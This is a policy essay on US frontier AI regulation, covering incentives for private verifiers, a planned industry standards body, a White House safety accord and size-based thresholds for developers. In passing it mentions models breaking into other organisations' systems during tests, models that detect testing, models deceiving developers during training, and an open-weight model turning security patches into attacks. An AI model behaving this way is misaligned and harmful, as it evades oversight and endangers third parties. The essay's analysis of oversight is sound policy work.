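### When the market rewards laxity

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model of a regulatory market to study how a government should pay private regulators. In the model, AI companies can develop systems safely or cut corners, and regulators can invest in good evaluations or save the money. Companies and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies earn more.

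Paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour works badly, because companies cut corners only when their regulator would not catch them. Regulators therefore catch no one, and those that spent money on better tests do not recover it. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

As a simplified example, suppose careful evaluation costs a verifier $2 million more than a cursory check, and the payment under either scheme is $10 million.

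| Verifier | How companies respond | Result if paid only for catches | Result if paid unless it missed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | They behave safely | Loses $2 million | Gains $8 million |
| Careless | They cut corners | Gains nothing | Gains $10 million, or nothing if the government finds out |

The recommended scheme is better, but it works only if the government finds enough of the failures that the verifier should have caught. With these figures, it must find over 20% of them, or a careless verifier will earn more on average than a careful one. A licensing office with a handful of staff might not find that many. The result comes from a model, not a real market, though the mechanism is plausible.

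The FRONTIER Act is closer to the recommended scheme than to a bounty. A verifier would normally keep its licence and clients, but could lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and that the developer had failed to correct it adequately. The bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, with an exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so losing the licence would be their main risk.

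But developers would choose their verifiers and presumably pay them, whereas the government pays the regulators in the model. A verifier that demanded expensive corrections might lose its client to a more lenient competitor. The July bill bars developers from tying an annual auditor's pay to the audit's result, but it leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.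 Measuring pollution is much easier than judging an AI developer's safeguards, so a lenient AI verifier would probably be harder to catch.

### Too few verifiers

A shortage of qualified verifiers is a concern as well as leniency. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, warns that a few qualified firms with long waiting lists could keep new competitors out as effectively as a ban. The newsletter acknowledges that the FRONTIER Act would not require small developers to hire a verifier.

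The July bill would probably not delay releases, even for the largest developers. A developer would not need a verifier's approval to release a model, and the duty to hire a verifier would begin at least a year after the government licensed one with room for clients. A shortage of verifiers would therefore weaken or delay supervision before it delayed any model. The objection is stronger against MONITOR, which combines outside verifiers with compulsory approval. If the verifiers had no time to test a model, the developer might have to delay its release.

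Government testing would avoid the need to create a new industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a separate plan that also relied on private assessors, notes that there are only about five frontier labs and that the government could test their models faster and more independently. Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. But the government has a capacity problem too. The Institute says a government testing requirement would have real force only once CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

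The small number of labs also makes competition among verifiers less attractive. If three verifiers shared five clients, at least one would have a single client, and losing that client could put it out of business. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on verifiers' numbers, capacity and independence. These reports would help Congress notice such dependence, but letting the government assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers, as in the Gujarat experiment, would do more to prevent it.

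## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body to write safety standards for frontier AI, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They first wanted the federal government to oversee it, as the SEC oversees FINRA, but the current plan involves no government oversight. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with the other two companies, but as of early December none of the three had announced a launch. Separately, six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

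### How the plan lost its supervisor

Demis Hassabis proposed the idea in a July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, while he was running Google's AI work. He stepped down in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The essay called on the United States to create a standards body like FINRA, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

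This body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. All other models would be exempt. Developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test these models for dangerous skills, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

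Hassabis suggested updating the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the tests at first, but the body would later write its own and withhold them so that developers couldn't tune models to pass. Secrecy would also suit the biological-weapons test M. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with the direction but had argued in June for a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models. TechCentral points out that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

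The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled. Li (李) gives the fullest account in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article based on reporting by the American technology publication The Information. Li blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) draws on the same reporting and says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, which could also be true.

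Accounts also differ on what Zuckerberg told the president. The Next Web reports that, according to a senior White House official, Zuckerberg opposed the plan in a phone call with Trump. Another person told Politico that Zuckerberg only wanted the body's appointees to share Trump's light-touch approach. According to Li, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

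*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported the companies' talks on 14 September, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement the next day. On 24 September, The Information published the body's provisional name and said that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Reported functions and open questions

According to Li, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out promises they have already made, and qualify independent auditors. It could therefore publish M and certify the firms that run it, without testing any models itself.

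The working group has not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's CAISI already tests some models, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up and want the authority to run additional tests. Nobody has decided how the two would divide the work.

Membership is undecided too. The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Li reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold for evaluation. It is unclear what would happen if such a developer refused to take part.

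It is unclear from the reports who would fund the body or how its board would be independent of the companies. The working group has discussed candidates for senior posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some of these people had not been approached. Finding independent experts is difficult because many of the people best qualified to judge frontier models, including Christiano, have ties to a developer, a testing organisation or the government.

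### What FINRA has that the new body would lack

The companies describe FINRA as their model, but most of FINRA's power comes from federal law.

| | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A federal statute | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost every firm that trades securities with the public | Undecided, with no law to compel anyone |
| Supervisor | The SEC, which can reject or rewrite rules | None planned |
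| Funding | Compulsory fees from over 3,000 firms | Undecided |
| Board | Majority from outside the industry | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | Not set out |
| Appeals | An internal council, the SEC and then a federal court | Not set out |

FINRA's compulsory membership is probably the most important difference, because a broker that FINRA expels has to close. Members of the AI authority could agree by contract to pay fines for, say, releasing a model without running M, and a court might enforce that agreement. But a member that expected a large fine, or disliked M, could leave as soon as the contract allowed and go on selling its models. It would lose only some reputation and perhaps some customers, unless governments or large buyers began to insist on membership.

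Relying on a few members for funding would also make the authority vulnerable. If three companies paid equal shares, any one of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving. The IASB gave up company donations when its donors had much less influence than that. A levy on more AI companies would help, but without a law they could refuse to pay.

Because the planned body would be purely private and exercise no government power, it would avoid the constitutional problem that American courts found in the horseracing law. If Congress made the body's rules binding while the three developers still controlled it, the arrangement would raise the same problem as the coal law in the 1936 case.

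### What there is to standardise

The authority could draw on the safety frameworks that the leading developers already publish and on ISO's general standards for managing risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with standards such as ISO 31000, which covers risk management in any organisation, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices.

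The frameworks are more specific than the standards. They usually name the dangers in advance, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and tie particular safeguards to particular test results. The standards describe a procedure for finding risks, estimating them, deciding which are acceptable, reducing the others and recording the reasons. A company that followed the procedure properly might discover a danger that nobody had listed. But the procedure gives little help with how to test a frontier model, and the standards bodies do not revise it often enough to keep up with the technology.

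Ziosi and colleagues found that several frameworks provide for reporting serious incidents, which the general risk standards do not explicitly cover. Outside testing also appears in some frameworks but rarely in the standards. Incident reporting and outside testing are two of the planned authority's main functions, so it would have to start from the developers' own practices rather than copy ISO's text.

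The frameworks and the standards also differ in how they define a model that is too dangerous. A framework usually sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A risk-management standard uses the likelihood and severity of harm. The aviation industry's limit for catastrophic failures, for example, is less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Frontier frameworks rarely contain such a number.

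The choice can change which safeguards a developer needs. Suppose two models would each give an attacker a 1% chance of making a working biological weapon, and that one user in ten million would try in any year. One developer offers its model to 100 million people and the other to 10,000 researchers. On average, the first model would lead to ten attempts a year and one successful attack every ten years, and the second to one successful attack every 100,000 years. The models are equally capable, so they cross the same capability threshold, but the risk from the first is 10,000 times as high.

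Nobody knows the two probabilities in this example, but a developer can test what its model does, which is a good reason to use capability thresholds. A threshold still rests on a judgement about likelihood and severity, even if the developer never writes it down. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards state how thresholds relate to likelihood and severity, and explain how developers should deal with uncertainty. An authority writing M would therefore have to decide whether a failed test always stops a release, or whether the developer may argue that few people will have access to the model.

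The body would also need a common risk scale. Some developers have one threshold for each danger and others have several, and there is no evidence that one company's "high" corresponds to another's. Even within one framework, the same level for two dangers may not mean the same amount of risk.

A related problem is the baseline against which developers measure risk. OpenAI considers marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If that baseline includes competitors' models, each release could make the next one look safer, and the total risk could keep growing while every developer stayed within its own limits. A common standard could set one baseline for all developers.

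### The White House accord and its dates

While the three companies were planning their authority, the White House reached a separate agreement with them and three others. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed a one-page accord. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives its wording. Each company promises four layers of control:

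- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as they should
- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

In *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Stan (2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg drafted the accord and notes that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord's design fits Zuckerberg's view that each company should take its own precautions, since each company hires its own auditor and no joint body tests the models.

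The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who led the SEC during Trump's first term and so once supervised FINRA. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates from the White House's statement:

| By | What each company should have done |
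|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its internal safety team, engaged an outside auditor and announced a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted its own minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, convened the board committee to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The controls should, among other things, prevent models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted by CNA. They respond to tests in which models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Their reports go to each company's board, and the accord does not require anyone to publish them.

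### Whether this counts as endorsement

The accord names no outside standard and creates no legal duty, so it is not an endorsement. Each company sets its own "minimum internal standards", which are due in January.

This leaves the auditors with little to measure against. They must assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a company with weak plans could pass. The same could happen under Illinois's audit law, although that law at least makes the audit compulsory. The deadlines make matters worse, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. The planned authority that is supposed to decide who is qualified to audit may not exist when the auditors are hired.

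The auditors also have no established method to borrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the lack of standardised external audits as one reason outsiders have done so little to check whether developers follow their frameworks. Auditors of company accounts, by contrast, can rely on accounting standards that define a correct set of accounts.

The accord may still have some indirect legal effect. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends it partly because the FTC might punish a company that breaks a public promise. If a signatory had no auditor on 1 January, the FTC would have a fairly clear promise to enforce. A promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to enforce, because a company could call almost any controls robust. A developer could also write its commitments under the accord into the safety framework that California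 requires, and would then break state law if it ignored them.

Cato sees an advantage in letting companies choose their auditors without government licensing, because licensing might slow the work and make it rigid. The pollution audits in Gujarat give reason to doubt this, since the accord leaves each developer to choose and pay its own auditor. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. That could provide some outside check on who does the audits, even if it doesn't supply a common test.

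The accord could later lead to government endorsement. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and acknowledged that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If the planned authority published M and the signatories told their auditors to check for it, M would become a common requirement for six companies, but only by agreement. Congress or an agency would still have to make it binding on them and everyone else.

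### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

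It is reasonable to worry that the authority's founders might favour tests that suit their own products, because the authority would decide which models count as frontier models and what tests they must pass. For example, a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release would be easy to meet for a company that runs its models on its own servers, but impossible for one that lets people download its weights, however safe its model was. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, but the companies that gain from it should not be the only ones voting on it. Li reports that some people in the industry fear the authority will keep open-source developers out of standard-setting.

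Hassabis's original plan partly addresses this by exempting models below the frontier, giving open-source developers seats on the board, and including a federal supervisor that could reject unfair rules. The three companies' version has no such supervisor, and they have not said whether it will keep the seats for open-source developers.

Cohere's later conduct suggests that it objects to the three companies' approach. In November 2026, it joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and six other companies in signing an international declaration on AI safety. Six governments, including Canada and France, also backed the declaration. The companies agreed to develop and follow common technical standards and to allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed at the time of BetaKit's report,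 and nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce the commitments.

Antitrust law is a more immediate problem than the choice of tests. Competitors often agree on technical standards, and publishing a common method for running M would probably be fairly safe. An agreement to delay new models is riskier, because antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from jointly restricting what they sell. In September, Amodei asked for antitrust permission to let rivals coordinate a slower pace. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and the signatories' regular meetings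 under the accord could raise similar concerns.

The loss of government oversight therefore matters most for the slowdown that Hassabis wanted the body to be able to coordinate. A federal agency could have ordered or approved a delay under a law written for that purpose. Without such a law, three companies that agree to wait until all their models pass M may have to defend the agreement in court. Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the task force that set the accord's deadlines, so he is encouraging the companies to work on safety while warning them about exemptions. These positions are consistent if he wants each company to act separately.

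### Meta's objection and the doubts about self-policing

Meta opposes the plan but has not formally refused to join, and the authority has no membership rules yet. Gold reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against it. In public, he argues that each developer already has enough reason to be careful, because customers will avoid models they can't trust and a company whose model causes harm faces heavy liability. He told other developers that they could hire independent evaluators, as Meta does, and cited Meta's delay of its Muse agent to improve security, which it did without asking anyone else to wait.

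These incentives work best for harms that are common and easy to trace. A customer can tell when a model writes bad code, but not whether its developer properly tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons. Liability deters a company less when the damage could exceed everything it owns. Developers are also hard to compare when evaluators use different methods, which is the problem a common standard is supposed to solve.

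Others think the planned authority would do too little. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI. In 2023 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum to advance technical evaluations and support industry standards, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Three years later, three of the four founders are planning another body with some of the same aims. One person who worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem.

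The most persuasive reply is that writing a standard is separate from enforcing it and can begin without Congress. The American grid's voluntary standards were weak for decades, but FERC could later make 83 of them mandatory at once. If the authority produced a good version of M in 2027, a future law could adopt it much faster than an agency could write one from scratch.

This argument holds only if the authority produces standards that outsiders would want to adopt. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. Gadinis also co-wrote the study of how the ISSB's climate standards spread, and the ISSB shows that a private body can write rules that many governments accept. But the ISSB has trustees above it, and no company it writes rules for has comparable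 control over its budget. Even before any law required it, the AI companies could set up their authority in the same way, with outside trustees, several years of funding paid in advance and no company power to dismiss the people who write the tests.

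## Can frontier AI developers be phased in by size?

Whoever writes the standards for frontier AI, a government that adopts them has to decide which developers they bind and from when. Most climate disclosure rules began with the largest companies. The argument for doing the same with frontier developers has four premises:

- Large developers can afford the duties, and small ones might not be able to.
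- Large developers account for most of the risk.
- Small developers will learn from the large ones and comply more cheaply later.
- Little goes wrong while the small ones wait.

Governments could largely take the last premise for granted in climate reporting, because a late report from a small company harms few people, but it is the weakest of the four premises when applied to frontier AI.

### What the duties cost

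The published cost estimates are rough, and they come from people with opposite views of regulation. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), which recommended stricter rules than the EU was then negotiating, estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. Rinehart's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), which criticised the RAISE Act, used leading language models to estimate the work required by an early version of it. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, which uses a similar method, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable".

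If an hour of this work costs $200, the highest first-year estimate is $562,000. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer at California's $500 million threshold, but 11% for a start-up with revenue of $5 million.

Few start-ups of that size train frontier models, though. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a threshold at that level automatically exempts smaller developers. For a firm that spends $100 million on a training run, another $562,000 adds about 0.6%. Cost is therefore a weak reason to defer requirements for firms that train frontier models, although it is a good reason to leave out other firms.

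Audits may be an exception, because they can take much more of a firm's time than reports do. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small start-ups without the capacity for even a basic audit might decide not to launch a product.

### Whether large firms hold most of the danger

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier rules should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

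Their best argument is that some risks come from how a firm operates, regardless of its models' properties. A foreign state might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a firm might have a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks sensitive biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. A rule based on assessing each model separately would miss these risks.

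A revenue threshold can miss a firm that has a very capable model but little revenue. Z.ai, a developer in Beijing, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of California's $500 million threshold. According to CAISI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it came out in June 2026. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, it will pass $500 million in 2028, and a California-style law would impose the heavier duties on the firm from 2029.

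Z.ai's models are already good at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 with older closed models, which people can use only through the developer. It reports that on short tasks GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. The model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

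Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this objection and reply that rules for the largest firms would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems carry risks of their own, such as deceiving their developers during training. But they concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier.

Among companies that sell access to their models, a larger firm also has more users, and so more people who might misuse its model. This doesn't hold for open weights, which can reach millions of people without earning the developer anything. Overall, size seems a reasonable guide to risks such as theft and sabotage, but a poor one to whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

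### Four developers and four triggers

The choice of trigger matters most for unusual firms. The four developers below are invented. M is again the biological-weapons test, which a model fails if it gives substantial help with a weapon.

| Developer | Revenue last year | AI spending over three years | Training compute (operations) | Result on M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | $80 billion | $120 billion | 8 × 10^26 | Fails |
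| Mid-sized firm | $300 million | $2 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Passes |
| Private laboratory | None | $4.5 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Fails |
| Distiller | $20 million | $60 million | 4 × 10^24 | Fails |

The mid-sized firm sells translation software and left most biology out of its training data. The private laboratory is funded by investors and uses its model only for its own research. The distiller trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation.

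The revenue trigger used here is California's $500 million a year. The combined trigger is the FRONTIER Act's test for a large developer, which requires both revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months. The compute trigger is 10^26 operations.

| Developer | Revenue | Revenue and spending | Training compute | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it |
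| Mid-sized firm | Rightly leaves it out | Covers it needlessly | Covers it needlessly | Rightly leaves it out |
| Private laboratory | Misses it | Misses it | Covers it | Covers it |
| Distiller | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Covers it |

The revenue test misses two of the three dangerous models. It correctly leaves out the mid-sized firm, but would have done so even if the firm's model had failed M. The combined test does worst, since it misses the same two models and also covers the mid-sized firm needlessly. Adding a spending test doesn't bring in the laboratory, because a developer has to meet both conditions and the laboratory has no revenue.

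A test based on spending alone works better. If the laboratory spends its money evenly, its $1.5 billion a year meets Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, while the mid-sized firm's spending of about $670 million does not. New York's legislators originally chose a similar test, covering developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* points out that this would have included companies with no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence. The final law uses revenue instead, which is worse in this respect.

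A firm could try to evade a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely succeed, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and because so few firms are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. However, any spending test set high enough to exempt start-ups will also exempt a firm that cheaply trains its model on the outputs of a frontier model, a technique called distillation.

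### Why computing power has become a worse guide

Legislators chose training compute because it was easy to measure and, at the time, predicted a model's capability fairly well. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that developers needed ever larger amounts of scarce chips and energy to improve their models, so regulators could see which developers were doing this and roughly predict the results. Even then, compute was only a proxy for capability. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses it as an initial filter and considers direct capability tests among the alternatives.

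The relationship has since weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computing power when a user asks a question, and o1-mini, a much smaller version. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

More recent estimates show that models with similar abilities can use very different amounts of compute. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5 and xAI's Grok 4 scores 147.4. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10^24 operations and xAI about 5 × 10^26, over a hundred times as many. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, and DeepSeek's model came out five months later, when better methods were available. Still, the DeepSeek model falls below even the EU's threshold of 10^25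 operations.

It is also increasingly unclear which computing power to count. If the distiller pays for a stronger model to write its training data, the computing power used to produce that data might or might not count towthe distiller's total. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this question about synthetic data in general, and similar ones about failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. Two states could set the same threshold and still disagree about whether a model meets it. New York's first version of RAISE addressed distillation by extending coverage to smaller models derived from large ones. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that the bill's high cost threshold narrowed the range of developers it covered, so the distiller would probably have been exempt anyway.

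The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has warned that relying on compute costs could flag harmless systems and miss smaller, riskier models, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. The mid-sized firm is an example of the first problem, and the distiller is an example of the second.

### The trouble with testing for capability

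Capability has a perfect record in the table only because the table assumes M is infallible. A real test would miss some dangerous models, especially those that can detect when they are being tested.

Another problem with a capability trigger is that it doesn't require developers to run M, since their obligations begin only once a model fails it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a trigger would encourage developers not to look for dangerous properties. They add that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that a model may acquire them in the middle of training, when they are hardest to detect.

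Which developers are covered also depends on how the rules define a frontier model. Under the EU AI Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models (*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, 2025). This keeps the definition current, but a model can fall behind the frontier without becoming less dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses a wider definition that includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best. That would cover most developers that distil other models, but not a specialised biological model that scores poorly on general tests.

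The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop and update a definition based on the capabilities relevant to each risk. This seems better than either general ranking, but a government would still have to decide which developers to test before it knows what their models can do. It can use a simple, rough measure for that, such as a score on public benchmarks or training compute with a low enough threshold.

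### What small developers would learn by waiting

Singapore's regulators expected smaller companies to learn from larger ones' climate reports. Small AI developers could likewise copy a published safety framework, and *Frontier AI Auditing* expects lessons from one company's audit to help others.

Some of the most important knowledge is harder to pass on. Much of M would have to stay secret, so a small developer couldn't learn to run it by reading a large one's report. The large firms' safeguards may not transfer either. These firms monitor users, filter requests and ban accounts, but UK AISI points out that developers cannot apply these measures universally once they release a model's weights. Developers can still train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training easily.

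Distillation lets small developers acquire abilities without the safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped with hacking tasks without objection. The article also suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did badly on the hardest of these tasks, which would mean the copying is imperfect.

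Auditors would probably learn more from a delay than small developers would. An auditor who has examined three large developers should be able to examine a fourth developer faster and better. This is a good argument for auditing large firms first, but it doesn't justify leaving a small firm's model untested in the meantime.

### How long a dangerous model could go uncovered

Suppose duties for large developers start the day a frontier model first fails M. Smaller developers trail the frontier by L months and get a deferral of D months. A small developer could then have an equally dangerous model from month L but no duties until month D. The gap is D − L months, or zero if the deferral is shorter than the lag.

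There are several recent measurements of L, mostly for open-weight or Chinese models:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between open and closed models from January to May 2026. In October it put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.
- UK AISI also measured hacking, and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
- CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.
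- *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.
- Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

If L is seven months, a two-year deferral leaves a gap of 17 months. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year on Epoch's index since September 2024. At that rate, it would advance about 20 points in 17 months, which is roughly the difference between o1-mini and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. A five-year deferral like Singapore's would leave a gap of 53 months.

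Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the law starts on the day the danger appears. Illinois, for example, left about 18 months between signing its audit law and the first audits. If the duties on large firms begin a year after the frontier model first fails M, most small developers will have caught up by then, and the gap will last for the whole deferral. The months in the table run from the start of the large firms' duties.

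| Lag behind the frontier | 24-month deferral, law starts at once | 24-month deferral, law starts a year later | 6-month deferral, law starts at once | 6-month deferral, law starts a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 | 24 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 months | 17 | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| 14 months | 10 | 22 | 0 | 4 |

These figures depend on some doubtful assumptions. Some of the trailing models come from large companies such as Alibaba, so a small firm may be further behind. The lag on M may differ from the lag in hacking or general ability, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its results. The measurements also compare release dates, although developers have their models for some time before releasing them.

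The lag may also change. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI doesn't claim that open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the latest frontier models. But even a 14-month lag leaves at least ten months uncovered under a two-year deferral.

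One argument for giving small developers a delay is that defenders already have better models by the time small developers' models arrive. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for this reason. The argument has some force for hacking, because a company can use a frontier model to find and fix its own weaknesses first. But GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show the limit of this, since the fixes existed but hadn't reached users. Defences against a biological weapon, such as vaccines, would take much longer to distribute than a browser update.

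The gap may also continue after the deferral ends. If a small developer releases dangerous weights in month 10, imposing duties on it in month 24 does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### Other ways to phase in the rules

A government can phase in duties instead of firms. New York's law, like California's, does a version of this. It requires incident reports from every frontier developer but safety frameworks only from large ones, as Davis Polk explains. A duty to report incidents puts little burden on a developer that has none, so there is hardly any case for delaying it.

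In Illinois, developers that qualify after audits begin in 2028 get 90 days to prepare rather than a new two-year deferral, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But a developer qualifies partly by revenue, so the 90 days would never begin for our private laboratory.

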